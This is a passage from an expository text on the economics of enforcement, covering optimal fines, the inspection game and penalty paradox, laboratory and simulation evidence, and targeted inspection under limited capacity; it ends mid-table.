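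A defender of large fines can answer that only violators bear this risk. If the rule sets a standard that everyone meets, nobody pays the fine, however large it is. Polinsky and Shavell agreed that the largest fine is best in that case, provided the enforcer makes no mistakes. Their objection therefore matters most when the enforcer expects some agents to break the rule and pay, as with a fine set equal to the harm.

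### Wrongful fines

Wrongful fines expose compliant agents to the same risk. In the earlier example, an enforcer that detected 20 per cent of violations and wrongly fined 5 per cent of compliant agents needed a fine of 667. If it cuts inspections to one-twentieth of their former level, p falls to 0.01, q falls to 0.0025, and the required fine rises to 100/0.0075, or about 13,333. A compliant agent loses 33 on average under either policy, but the cut replaces a 1-in-20 chance of paying 667 with a 1-in-400 chance of paying 13,333, which is two-thirds of the wealth of an agent with 20,000. If that agent has logarithmic utility, it would pay about 34 to avoid the first risk and about 55 to avoid the second.

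Polinsky and Shavell found that mistakes do not weaken the case for the maximal fine when agents are risk-neutral. When agents are risk-averse, mistakes can justify a substantially lower fine, because people who comply, and risk being fined by mistake, usually far outnumber those who don't. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued that enforcement costs should include the costs innocent people incur in defending themselves. A defender of large fines could propose spending some of the savings from rare inspections on making them more accurate. This would strengthen deterrence but reduce the savings that made rare inspection attractive.

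### What the agent can pay

Raising a fine beyond what the agent can pay adds no deterrence. If an agent can pay at most 2,000, a fine of 10,000 is in practice a fine of 2,000. Deterring a violation worth 100 then requires a detection probability of at least 100/2,000, or 5 per cent, however large the nominal fine is. The table shows how much three agents gain or lose by violating rather than complying when each faces the same nominal expected fine of 100.

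| Detection probability | Nominal fine | Risk-neutral, can pay in full | Logarithmic utility, wealth 20,000 | Risk-neutral, can pay at most 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0 | −38 | +80 |

Further down the table, the enforcer deters the agent with logarithmic utility more strongly but stops deterring the agent with little money. An enforcer that faces both agents and can't tell them apart has to keep p at 0.05 to deter both.

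Violators may pay less than the nominal fine because they can't afford it or because agencies don't collect it. Van Rooij and Fine report in *How to Punish a Corporation* that several American enforcement agencies collected well under half of the fines they issued, and that the Department of Justice collected only 4 per cent of the penalties imposed. A violator who expects to escape payment will be less deterred by a large fine.

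Limited wealth lowers the largest useful fine, but the cheapest way to deter the poorer agent is still to fine it everything it can pay, 2,000, and inspect just enough to reach p = 0.05. An enforcer can also change who pays the fine or what the fine is for. Polinsky and Shavell suggested fining an employer when the employee who broke the rule can't pay. They also compared fining a company for a chemical spill with fining it for using a substandard tank. If the tank has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage, a $1 million fine for using it deters as well as a $10 million fine for the spill, assuming that the enforcer always detects both. The company is more likely to be able to pay the smaller fine.

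Prison is the usual penalty for offenders who cannot pay a fine, but it undermines the argument that severe penalties are cheap, because the state pays for the cells and guards and nobody receives what the prisoner loses. Becker, and later Polinsky and Shavell, treated prison as a real cost to society. Polinsky and Shavell recommended raising the fine to its maximum before adding any prison sentence.

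Fines for many offences are also far below what violators could pay. Polinsky and Shavell noted that most American parking fines were below $50 and that the usual penalty for underpaying income tax was about 20 per cent of the shortfall. The audit rate was 1.7 per cent in 1995, so a taxpayer could expect to pay back only about two cents for each dollar evaded. Polinsky and Shavell argued that enforcers could double fines like these, inspect less and keep deterrence the same. This proposal is much more modest than taking everything a violator owns, and it avoids most of the objections to extreme fines.

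### Small and large violations

An enforcer that imposes the maximum fine for a small violation cannot punish a large one more heavily. Bentham saw this problem in punishing thefts of five and ten shillings equally. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence, a term that apparently comes from Stigler.

Suppose the detection probability is 0.03, the largest possible fine is 10,000, and an agent would gain 350 from a small violation or 500 from a large one. If both carry the maximum fine, the expected fine is 300 either way. The agent would net 50 from the small violation and 200 from the large one, so it commits the large one. If the enforcer cuts the fine for the small violation to 3,333, its expected fine falls to 100, and the agent commits the small violation instead because it now nets 250. However, agents who would gain between 100 and 300 from the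 small violation, and who previously complied, will start committing it. Polinsky and Shavell found that some reduction in the fine for the smaller act is still worthwhile when the larger act does more harm and enforcement is too weak to deter everyone it should.

The enforcer might instead keep both fines at the maximum and investigate large violations more thoroughly. Stigler expected governments to pursue serious offenders more tenaciously, and in Becker's figures for seven American felonies, the more serious ones had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms. But an enforcer can't always set separate detection probabilities for different offences. A police officer beside a road sees litterers, speeders and drivers who run red lights. Polinsky and Shavell showed that when one patrol produces the same detection probability p for all offences, the worst offence should determine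 the amount of patrolling. That much patrolling makes detection of the minor offences fairly likely, so moderate fines are enough for them.

### Reluctance to punish

The argument for large fines also treats p as independent of F. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. He cited eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, where many lesser offences carried the death penalty but courts seldom carried it out. If courts impose a fine of 10,000 in only half of the cases that inspectors prove, an enforcer that detects 1 per cent of violations achieves an expected fine of 50, not 100, and has to double its inspections to make up the difference. Very large penalties may also lead violators to spend more on concealment.

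An enforcer can limit this problem by making fines automatic, as the European Union does for companies that report a shortage of emission allowances. But automatic fines also remove the court's discretion in hard cases, such as those where the inspector may have made a mistake, so they are easier to defend when the facts are not in dispute.

### The evidence on certainty and severity

A proportional rise in the fine should deter a risk-averse agent more than the same proportional rise in p. For the earlier agent with logarithmic utility, if p is 0.01 and the fine is 5,000, violating is better than complying by about 43. Doubling p makes violating worse than complying by about 15, while doubling the fine makes it worse by about 38. The two changes are equivalent for a risk-neutral agent, and only a risk-seeking agent should respond more to p.

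Research on crime mostly points to certainty as the stronger deterrent. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed some twenty years of work by economists and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reached a similar conclusion after examining five studies of imprisonment that he considered convincing:

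- A randomised trial found that people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced the imminent threat of a short jail term.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with a sentence of 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a comparable group.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
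- Florida's crime records showed almost no drop in offending at 18, when adult courts and their harsher punishments take over.
- Young men in a national survey thought jail for car theft more likely once they reached the age of adult jurisdiction, by about 5 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

Nagin concluded that lengthening an already long sentence deters few additional crimes. The first year in prison is a serious threat, but adding a year to a 20-year sentence makes little difference. In the survey of young men, a higher perceived chance of jail didn't noticeably change behaviour, which complicates the usual claim that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Nagin therefore narrowed the claim to the certainty of being caught, as distinct from the certainty of what happens afterwards.

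None of these studies compares policies with equal expected fines, and neither do the usual estimates for policing. In the policy commentary *Certainty as a foundation for justice*, Hahn (2025) puts the reduction in crime at 1 to 2 per cent for a 10 per cent rise in imprisonment and 5 to 10 per cent for a 10 per cent rise in police numbers. But imprisonment can rise because courts convict more people or because they impose longer sentences, and more police may prevent crimes by their presence as well as catch more offenders. The figures are a reasonable guide to spending on police or prisons. They are much less useful for deciding whether an inspector should conduct fewer audits and impose higher fines, because a longer sentence is expensive and a larger fine is not.

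Evidence on companies is more relevant but less clear. Van Rooij and Fine report that Sally Simpson and colleagues analysed 116 studies and found no consistent deterrent effect of punishment on corporate offending. The evidence on inspection frequency was too mixed to support a conclusion. Van Rooij and Fine still recommend focusing on making punishment more certain, and suggest that earlier increases in enforcement may have left its probability too low to matter. That is possible, but the same results would appear if more frequent inspections had little effect at any level.

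### Why certainty might matter more

Judges had long held that the chance of conviction mattered more than the sentence, and early estimates from American states supported this view. Becker's explanation, which followed from his model, was that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced. But the estimates were weak evidence. Nagin explains that state comparisons from that period couldn't separate the fear of prison from the effect of locking offenders up, or show whether punishment was changing crime or the reverse.

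Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, tested Becker's explanation that certainty deters more than severity because offenders are risk-seeking. Their experiment was designed to exclude stigma and impatience. Risk-averse participants responded more to severity, as the theory predicts. Risk-seeking participants responded more to certainty, also as predicted, but only when the penalty was so severe and frequent that the offence lost money on average. They did not when offending was profitable or broke even, so a taste for risk does not explain certainty's advantage in those cases.

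People may appear to like risk for reasons specific to prison. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that much of the harm from a sentence, such as the stigma, may come with even a short stay. Ten years in prison is then less than ten times as bad as one, and a one-in-ten chance of ten years is less frightening than a certainty of one year. The same person could still be risk-averse about money, in which case evidence from prison sentences would be a poor guide to fines.

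Discounting has a similar effect, because offenders give less weight to the later years of a long sentence. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a 20-year sentence is only about 39 per cent more of a threat than a 10-year one, whereas doubling the chance of a 10-year sentence doubles the threat. This explanation also fits prison better than fines, because delaying payment reduces the threat of a fine by the same proportion whether the fine is large or small.

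Nagin noted that an arrest may bring the disapproval of family and friends and damage a person's career even if the sentence is light. Suppose detection costs a violator 300 in lost reputation on top of the fine. The total expected penalty is 0.2 × (500 + 300) = 160 with frequent inspection and 0.01 × (10,000 + 300) = 103 with rare inspection. Frequent inspection will then deter a risk-neutral agent more, although the expected fine is the same. This explanation could apply to a company that loses customers after a violation becomes public.

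Agents may also misjudge the probability of detection. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review, describes the idea that people overestimate the probability of rare events, so a small increase in a very low chance of detection can have a large effect. Other agents may treat a 1 per cent chance as zero, in which case a larger fine won't deter them. Polinsky and Shavell replied that misperception doesn't by itself overturn the argument for the largest fine, because the enforcer can still raise the fine and inspect less as long as the perceived fine rises with the actual one. This reply fails if perceived risk falls to zero before actual risk does, and an enforcer would need to know the level of actual risk at which that happens.

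Learning could produce the same result without any error in reasoning. An agent that relies on its own experience has about a 60 per cent chance of committing 50 violations without a fine when p is 0.01, but only about one chance in 70,000 when p is 0.2. The first agent may never have encountered the fine of 10,000. Experiments with repeated choices and studies of speeding tickets test how much that matters.

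## When the inspector also responds to incentives

So far the enforcer has chosen a detection probability and kept to it. But inspections cost money, and an inspector who expects to find nothing has a reason to skip them. Agents who notice this will start violating again. The inspection game models this situation by having an agent choose whether to violate while an inspector chooses whether to pay for an inspection.

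### The inspection game

The agent and the inspector choose without seeing each other's choice. The agent gains g from a violation and pays the fine F if the inspector checks. An inspection costs the inspector k, and the inspector earns a reward r, such as a bonus or a better chance of promotion, if it uncovers a violation. For now, an inspection always finds an existing violation, so the detection probability equals the inspection rate. The table uses g = 100, F = 500, k = 20 and r = 80.

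| | Inspector inspects | Inspector doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | Agent: g − F = −400; inspector: r − k = 60 | Agent: g = 100; inspector: 0 |
| Agent complies | Agent: 0; inspector: −k = −20 | Agent: 0; inspector: 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If the agent violates, the inspector gains by inspecting. If the inspector inspects, the agent gains by complying. Once the agent complies, the inspector can save 20 by not inspecting, and the agent can then safely violate again. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random with particular probabilities.

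Let x be the violation rate and y the inspection rate. A violation is worth g − yF to the agent. The agent would always violate if this were positive and never if it were negative, so it mixes only when

y = g/F = 100/500 = 20 per cent.

An inspection is worth xr − k to the inspector, who likewise mixes only when

x = k/r = 20/80 = 25 per cent.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, and the fine affects only the inspection rate. If the fine doubles to 1,000, inspections fall to 10 per cent and violations stay at 25 per cent. Violations may well drop at first, because inspectors are still checking 20 per cent of situations and a violation loses 100 on average. But inspectors then find too few violations to cover their costs, so they cut back until violating breaks even again.

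The result requires F > g and r > k. With a fine of 90, an agent would violate even if it were certain to be inspected, and the inspector would inspect every time. Raising that fine above 100 would cut violations from 100 per cent to 25 per cent, and further increases would leave them at 25 per cent.

This can happen even if agents don't randomise. Suppose their gains are spread evenly from 0 to 200 and the inspector can't tell them apart. In equilibrium, the quarter with gains above 150 violate, and the inspection rate is 150/500, or 30 per cent. Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate to 15 per cent, and the same quarter violate.

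Inspection accuracy affects the violation rate. If an inspection finds only 80 per cent of existing violations, the inspection rate must be 25 per cent to give a detection probability of 0.2. The inspector now expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 from inspecting a violator, so the violation rate rises from 25 per cent to 20/64, or about 31 per cent. Better instruments would bring the violation rate back towards 25 per cent by making inspections more rewarding.

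### The penalty paradox

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this game to attack the economic approach to crime. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) accused Becker and others of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is treating a rational opponent as if it were part of nature. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't do the same with the chance of being caught, because the police respond to how many people speed. Tsebelis concluded that larger penalties reduce enforcement and not crime. He drew the same conclusion about welfare programmes that make lawful life more attractive, since these also change only the public's payoffs.

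Tsebelis argued that the result does not require perfectly rational players, and that it also holds when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs or when people switch to whatever has been paying better. He extended it to games with many kinds of crime, except when a change in a player's payoffs alters which options that player mixes. For example, a larger fine for one offence could lead people to switch to another.

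His empirical support was indirect. Studies had found no consistent effect of harsher penalties on crime, and he took this as evidence for the game. But we would also expect a null result if offenders don't know the penalty or care little about the later years of a long sentence. A more specific test is whether inspections fall after a fine goes up.

Tsebelis advised changing the monitoring agency's payoffs. In the example, doubling the reward r to 160 halves violations to 12.5 per cent and leaves inspections at 20 per cent. Halving the cost of an inspection has the same effect.

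The paradox also depends on the agency's reward staying the same when the fine changes. If the agency keeps 16 per cent of each fine, it earns 80 from a fine of 500 and 160 from a fine of 1,000. Doubling the fine then halves both inspections and violations.

### Commitment and repetition

Suppose a law requires the inspector to check 21 per cent of situations. A violation then has an expected value of 100 − 0.21 × 500 = −5, so every agent in the example complies. The law also prevents the inspector from checking less often once they do.

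| | Fine | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspection cost per situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 500 | 20% | 25% | 4 |
| No commitment | 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 2 |
| No commitment, reward doubled | 500 | 20% | 12.5% | 4 |
| Commitment | 500 | just over 20% | 0 | just over 4 |
| Commitment | 1,000 | just over 10% | 0 | just over 2 |

Commitment by the inspector eliminates violations with almost no extra inspections and restores the role the fine has in Becker's argument. The earlier results on permit markets also rely on commitment.

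Tsebelis thought his result would still hold if the police were a Stackelberg leader, meaning that the public saw their inspection rate before choosing whether to violate. He reasoned that if the police inspected at a rate above g/F, the public would stop violating and the police would then want to inspect less. But a leader that has committed to a rate can't lower it. His argument explains why the inspection rate stays close to g/F, but not why a quarter of agents should keep violating when the leader can stop them by inspecting slightly more.

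The temptation makes commitment hard to maintain, because once everyone complies, each inspection loses the inspector 20 and catches no one. With the payoffs in the example, the inspector wouldn't choose to commit. It breaks even in equilibrium, where rewards for catches offset the losses from inspecting, but would lose 4.20 per situation under the 21 per cent rule. It has a reason to commit only if it cares about the violations themselves. Suppose each violation reduces its payoff by a further 20, whether or not it catches the violator. The equilibrium rates don't change, because inspecting doesn't undo the harm. But without commitment the inspector now loses 0.25 × 20 = 5 per situation, which is more than the 4.20 it would lose by committing.

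Repeated encounters can take the place of a binding rule. In *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990), Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis debated Tsebelis's original argument. William Bianco argued that the model should be a repeated game, and Peter Ordeshook criticized other parts of Tsebelis's case.

Repetition can give the inspector in the example a reason to keep inspecting. Suppose agents can see past inspection rates and comply as long as the inspector has kept to 21 per cent, but return to the equilibrium of the one-off game if it stops. By stopping, the inspector saves 4.20 now and loses 0.80 in every later period. It will keep inspecting if it values each period's payoff at least 84 per cent as much as the previous period's. An agency that expects to be abolished next year, or whose inspection record nobody can see, doesn't have this incentive.

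Commitment can also reverse the effect of rewarding inspectors. In a version of the game with the inspector as Stackelberg leader, Andreozzi (2004), *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations. The running example, with the harm of 20 included, suggests how this can happen. A leader that inspects just over 20 per cent of the time deters everyone and loses about 4 per situation. If it inspects just under 20 per cent of the time, everyone violates, and its average payoff from rewards, inspection costs and harm is about 0.2 × 60 − 20 = −8. It therefore prefers deterrence. If the reward doubles to 160, the payoff from inspecting just under 20 per cent of the time rises to about 0.2 × 140 − 20 = 8, and the inspector does better by letting everyone violate. Without commitment, the same doubling would halve violations.

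This conflicts with an older recommendation. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) quotes Becker and Stigler, who in 1974 preferred rewarding successful enforcement to penalising misconduct and weak enforcement. The study's model supports a balance between rewards and penalties, because police who face little penalty for wrongful arrests investigate less carefully, which weakens deterrence. Payment per catch is risky because it can lead officers to accept poor evidence and because it gives an agency that can set its own inspection rate an interest in a steady supply of violators.

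### Laboratory tests

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the penalty paradox at the University of Leipzig with 196 participants. They first earned money in a knowledge quiz. A computer then made half of them inspectors and the other half potential thieves, and regrouped them in each of 30 periods. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one person and received 10 if that person had stolen. The fine was 6 points for 15 periods and 25 points for the other 15, and half the sessions began with the higher fine.

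In equilibrium, the theft rate should be 5/10, or 50 per cent, under both fines. The inspection rate should fall from 83 per cent to 20 per cent when the fine rises. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give the range that contained the middle half of the period averages:

| | Equilibrium | Sessions with low fine first | Sessions with high fine first |
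|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, fine of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, fine of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, fine of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, fine of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The higher fine reduced both inspections and theft. *Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (2006), Rauhut's slides on the same experiments, estimates that the higher fine lowered theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15. Inspections fell, as Tsebelis predicted, but by about a quarter of the predicted 63 points.

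Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters people because their rationality is limited. But inspectors reduced their inspections only a little when the fine rose, which explains much of the fall in theft without any mistake by the thieves. At an inspection rate of 55 per cent, a theft under the fine of 6 earned 5 − 0.55 × 6 = 1.7 points on average. At 40 per cent, a theft under the fine of 25 lost 5 points on average, so it made sense to steal less. The thieves did not calculate perfectly either, since many continued to steal when it lost them points.

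The inspectors had little reason to adjust. According to the slides, a point was worth 10 cents to a potential thief but only 2 cents to an inspector. When 45 per cent of people stole, a habit of inspecting cost an inspector half a point, or one cent, per inspection. A professional agency with a tight budget might cut back much more after a fine rises, so the experiment may overstate how well larger fines work over a long period. Time may also matter, because *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) found that people learned slowly when it compared behaviour over the periods with a model in which players respond to the past frequency of their opponents' choices.

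In a later experiment with 200 participants, Rauhut (2015), *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, varied the inspectors' reward. Higher rewards reduced theft, as the equilibrium implies. They also increased inspections, although the equilibrium inspection rate, g/F, does not depend on the reward. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'. The laboratory results therefore supported Tsebelis's advice to change the inspector's payoffs more than his claim that fines don't matter.

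### Cycles of inspection and violation

An equilibrium does not explain how the two sides reach it, and sides that adapt gradually may never do so. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, studied populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large populations, the two rates change in proportion to

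x(1 − x)(g − yF) for violations, and

y(1 − y)(xr − k) for inspections.

The first expression is the same as the average shift of the policy-gradient learner described earlier, with the inspection rate y as the detection probability, but y now changes too.

In the running example, suppose that half of the agents violate and inspectors check half of all situations. A violation is worth 100 − 250 = −150, so violations fall. An inspection is worth 40 − 20 = 20, so inspections rise. Once violations drop below 25 per cent, inspections lose money and decline. Once inspections drop below 20 per cent, violating is profitable again and violations rise. When violations pass 25 per cent, inspections rise too and the cycle repeats. The two rates move around the equilibrium in a closed loop whose size depends on where they started. The same cycle could occur when developers train two programs against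 each other, such as a language model and its auditor.

The average violation rate over a complete loop is still k/r. Dividing the rate of change of y by y(1 − y) gives the rate of change of the log-odds of inspecting, which is xr − k. The log-odds end the loop where they began, so xr − k averages zero and x averages k/r. A similar argument shows that the inspection rate averages g/F. An enforcer that raises the fine just before violations are due to fall could easily credit the fine with the decline.

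A larger fine can also make the swings more extreme. In one of Ishikawa and Fontanari's examples, with one inspector for every ten citizens, the largest fines led to peaks at which almost every citizen violated, although the average share of violators was the same as under smaller fines.

Whether such loops occur in practice depends on how random people's choices are. Rauhut and Junker simulated 1,000 inspectors and 1,000 potential thieves who chose whatever they expected to benefit them, based on all their past encounters. Theft and inspection rates swung widely and averaged close to the equilibrium values. With a small random component added to each decision, the swings soon disappeared. With more randomness, the fine began to reduce theft.

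A version in which about half of each decision was random resembled the laboratory results. But this randomness pulls both rates towards 50 per cent, which is roughly where the participants' rates were. Rauhut and Junker also chose the amount of randomness to fit data they already had. The match therefore describes the results more than it independently tests how people decide.

### What changes in a finite population

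The loops above assume very large populations. Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. In each step, a randomly chosen citizen compares payoffs with another citizen and may copy the other's choice if it did better. Inspectors do the same among themselves. Because they only copy choices already in use in their group, an option that disappears never returns. Chance eventually removes one of the two options from each group, so every run ends with either all citizens violating or none.

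Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of payoffs. Violations nearly always died out when the fine was very large, because the loop then passes so close to zero violations that a random fluctuation can eliminate the last violators. They also died out when the fine was barely larger than the gain, because the loop then passes close to universal inspection. Once every inspector inspects, violating is no longer worthwhile and eventually disappears, although this can take an extremely long time. Violators were most likely to take over at intermediate fines. The researchers recommended that policymakers choose either strong or light penalties.

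That advice assumes that nobody experiments. In the model, a population in which everyone violates and nobody inspects can persist only because no inspector ever tries an inspection, which would earn r − k. If inspectors occasionally tried one, others would copy them and the cycle would start again. The same applies to a population in which nobody violates and nobody inspects. Q-learners experiment, so neither state would be permanent for them.

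A second assumption is that the probability of copying someone equals the difference in payoffs divided by the largest difference that can arise in either group, which is F − g = 400 in the running example. An inspector who skipped an inspection and sees a colleague catch someone therefore switches with probability 60/400, or 15 per cent. If the fine rises to 10,000, this falls to 0.6 per cent, while a caught violator who meets a compliant citizen is still certain to switch. A larger fine thus makes inspectors slow to adapt compared with caught violators, and Ishikawa and Fontanari partly attribute the disappearance of crime to this. The assumption seems hard to justify, since inspectors don't pay the fine. Still, the mechanism resembles what happened in Leipzig, where the fine reduced theft because inspectors didn't cut back enough.

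The fine again loses its effect when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens. The inspectors then adapt much faster than the citizens, and the outcome depends on whether the initial violation rate is above or below k/r. If it is above, all inspectors start inspecting and violations die out. If it is below, all inspectors stop and violations spread to everyone, provided again that no inspector ever resumes.

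### When a legislator sets the fine

In many countries, a legislature sets the fine and a separate agency decides how often to inspect. Tsebelis treated this as a two-stage game in which the legislature chooses the payoffs before the inspection game begins. If the agency can't commit, raising the fine doesn't lower violations, but it can still save money on inspections. In the example, raising the fine from 500 to 1,000 saves 2 per situation. This also leads to Becker's conclusion that fines should be very large, although here a large fine only reduces the cost of enforcement.

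*Optimal Fines for Environmental Noncompliance Under a Decentralized Enforcement Policy* examines a case in which a legislator may want to limit the fine. An autonomous agency can measure ambient pollution, the level in the surrounding environment, before deciding which firms to inspect. It can't commit to inspection probabilities, and it may enforce the rules more than the legislator wants. The best fine is infinitely large if the legislator decides whether ambient pollution is monitored, because the legislator can then prevent excessive enforcement by forbidding the monitoring. If the agency makes that decision, the legislator can use a finite fine to prevent excessive enforcement. This reason for limiting the fine applies regardless of what violators can afford or how they feel about risk.

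Enforcers, like the courts Becker described, may be reluctant to impose a very large fine. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, a 2015 IZA discussion paper, models this reluctance when the law is unclear. In the inspection game, it would lower the value the inspector places on a catch. If that value falls from 80 to 60, the violation rate rises from 25 per cent to 33 per cent.

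*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment on how the division of powers affects enforcement, with 675 participants in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. Another, the monitor, paid for a detection probability between 25 and 85 per cent. A taker who was caught lost the points and paid a sanction of 100 to 1,900 points. Depending on the group, the third member set the sanction, the monitor set it along with the detection probability, or a computer drew it at random.

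Monitors chose higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction. When the computer drew the sanction, detection did not vary with its size. If monitors had inspected only as much as deterrence required, they would have inspected less at higher sanctions. Deterring a risk-neutral taker needs a detection probability of about 68 per cent with a sanction of 700, but only 44 per cent with a sanction of 1,900.

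The monitors received no reward for catching anyone, so a purely selfish monitor would always have chosen the cheapest option, 25 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't test the equilibrium of the inspection game. But it suggests that some enforcers treat a severe sanction as a sign that the offence deserves attention, which would counteract the paradox.

The potential takers did not anticipate this. Before deciding, they stated the detection probability they expected at each possible sanction and were paid for correct answers. Their average estimates barely changed with the size of the sanction, regardless of who set it. A higher fine may therefore do little to convince people that inspections have become more frequent, and an enforcer that has committed to an inspection rate needs to publicize the rate itself. It can do so without revealing which sites it will visit. The choice of sites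 matters when some offer larger gains from violating than others.

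## Where to inspect when capacity is limited

Suppose a regulator oversees ten sites and can inspect two of them each week. A violation is worth 100 at every site, the law limits the fine to 250, and an inspection always finds an existing violation. Deterring a site then takes an inspection rate of 100/250 = 0.4. The regulator can average only 0.2 per site, so it has to choose which sites to leave undeterred.

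### Spreading or concentrating inspections

If the regulator picks two of the ten sites at random each week, every site faces an expected fine of 50, and all ten violate. If it announces a list of five sites and makes both inspections among them, those five face an inspection rate of 0.4 and comply. The other five know they won't be inspected and keep violating.

Concentrating inspections works here only because the regulator announces which sites are on the list. If the list were secret, each site would have an even chance of being on it and would still expect an inspection rate of 0.2. The length of the list matters too. A list of six lowers the rate for listed sites to 0.33, which deters nobody. Naming only the two sites that inspectors will visit deters just those two.

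Edward Lazear made this argument about traffic police and school exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). He argued that when police are few, they should announce which roads they are patrolling, because drivers will at least slow down there. When police are plentiful, or the fine is large compared with the benefit of speeding, they should keep their positions secret so that drivers slow down everywhere. In the example, a fine of 500 would lower the threshold to 0.2, so two random inspections would deter violations at all ten sites. Lazear also thought schools should announce what an exam will cover when pupils find learning hard, because those pupils might otherwise not study at all.

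In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010), Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd explained why police might watch an arbitrary group more closely even when everyone is equally likely to offend. They found support for their theory in Belgian police data on speeding. A crackdown can target a period as well as a place. The regulator could inspect four sites every other week and announce the weeks in advance, which would also halve violations. Choosing the sites or weeks at random shares the burden fairly.

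Concentrating inspections helps in the example because no site complies below an inspection rate of 0.4 and every site complies at that rate. If gains ranged evenly from 0 to 250, the share of sites that comply would equal the inspection rate. Two sites would then comply under either approach, as 20 per cent of ten with inspections spread evenly or 40 per cent of the five on the list. Spreading inspections evenly does better when low rates already deter many agents. If six of the ten sites gained only 50 from a violation, a rate of 0.2 would deter those six, whereas a random list of five would deter five.

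A regulator that can tell the sites apart can do better still. Deterring the six low-gain sites takes 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 inspections a week, and the remaining 0.8 deters two of the sites that gain 100, so eight comply. Starting with the high-gain sites would deter only six sites in total. A site that needs twice as many inspections should therefore come first only if its violations do more than twice as much harm.

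All of this relies on the inspector sticking to the plan, which is harder when inspections are concentrated on listed sites. Once those sites comply, an inspector rewarded for each catch would do better to inspect elsewhere. The policy is also weaker if drivers can switch to an unpatrolled road.

### Inspecting according to the agent's record

A regulator can also choose which agents to watch closely based on their past conduct, which gives those being watched a reason to comply so that they can leave the group. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) uses this idea to explain why firms might comply even when the expected fine is less than the cost of complying. In his model, a firm caught violating moves from a lenient group to a strict one, and a firm found complying in the strict group may return to the lenient one. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell,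 Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes the principle as punishing one-time violations too lightly so that firms have a stronger incentive to avoid repeating them.

In the ten-site example, inspectors check 10 per cent of the lenient group each week and fine nobody, but they move any violator they find to the strict group. In the strict group, they check 25 per cent of sites each week, fine violators 250, and release a site to the lenient group after 40 per cent of the inspections that find it complying. A complying site in the strict group therefore has a 0.25 × 0.4 = 10 per cent chance of release each week.

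The expected fine in the strict group is 62.5, so a violation there still earns 37.5 on average. But a site that violates gives up its chance of release. Let D be the value of being in the lenient group rather than the strict one. This week the difference is 100, because a lenient-group site violates and a strict-group site complies. On average, 80 per cent of the difference carries over to the next week, since there is a 10 per cent chance of being caught in one group and a 10 per cent chance of release from the other. If sites value next week's payoffs at 95 per cent of this week's,

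D = 100 + 0.95 × 0.8 × D, so D ≈ 417.

The chance of release is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 417, or about 40, which exceeds 37.5, so sites in the strict group comply. Sites move between the groups at equal rates, so on average each group has five sites, and the five in the strict group comply. The regulator makes 1.75 inspections a week, compared with two for the announced list.

The scheme needs patient agents. If sites valued next week's payoffs at only 90 per cent of this week's, the chance of release would be worth about 32 and they would violate in both groups. The scheme also needs a regulator committed to both strictness and leniency, which includes letting violators in the lenient group go without a fine.

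### Evidence from the Clean Air Act

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air pollution rules in a similar way. It can designate plants with serious or repeated violations as high priority violators, which brings more inspections, higher fines, and deadlines for fixing the problem. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that received this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The next year, it was fined twice as much for a small release as it had been for similar releases before the leak. The refinery lost the status in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

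To measure the value of this escalation, Blundell and colleagues used records on 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. They first estimated how inspections, violations, fines and changes of status depended on a plant's history, industry and location. They then looked for the costs that would best explain when plants chose to invest in pollution control, allowing these costs to differ between plants. For the most common type, an investment was as costly as a fine of about $450,000. With these estimates, they simulated how plants would respond to other fines. The averages per plant and quarter were:

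| Policy | Plants with high priority status | Plants inspected | Fines | Pollution damage |
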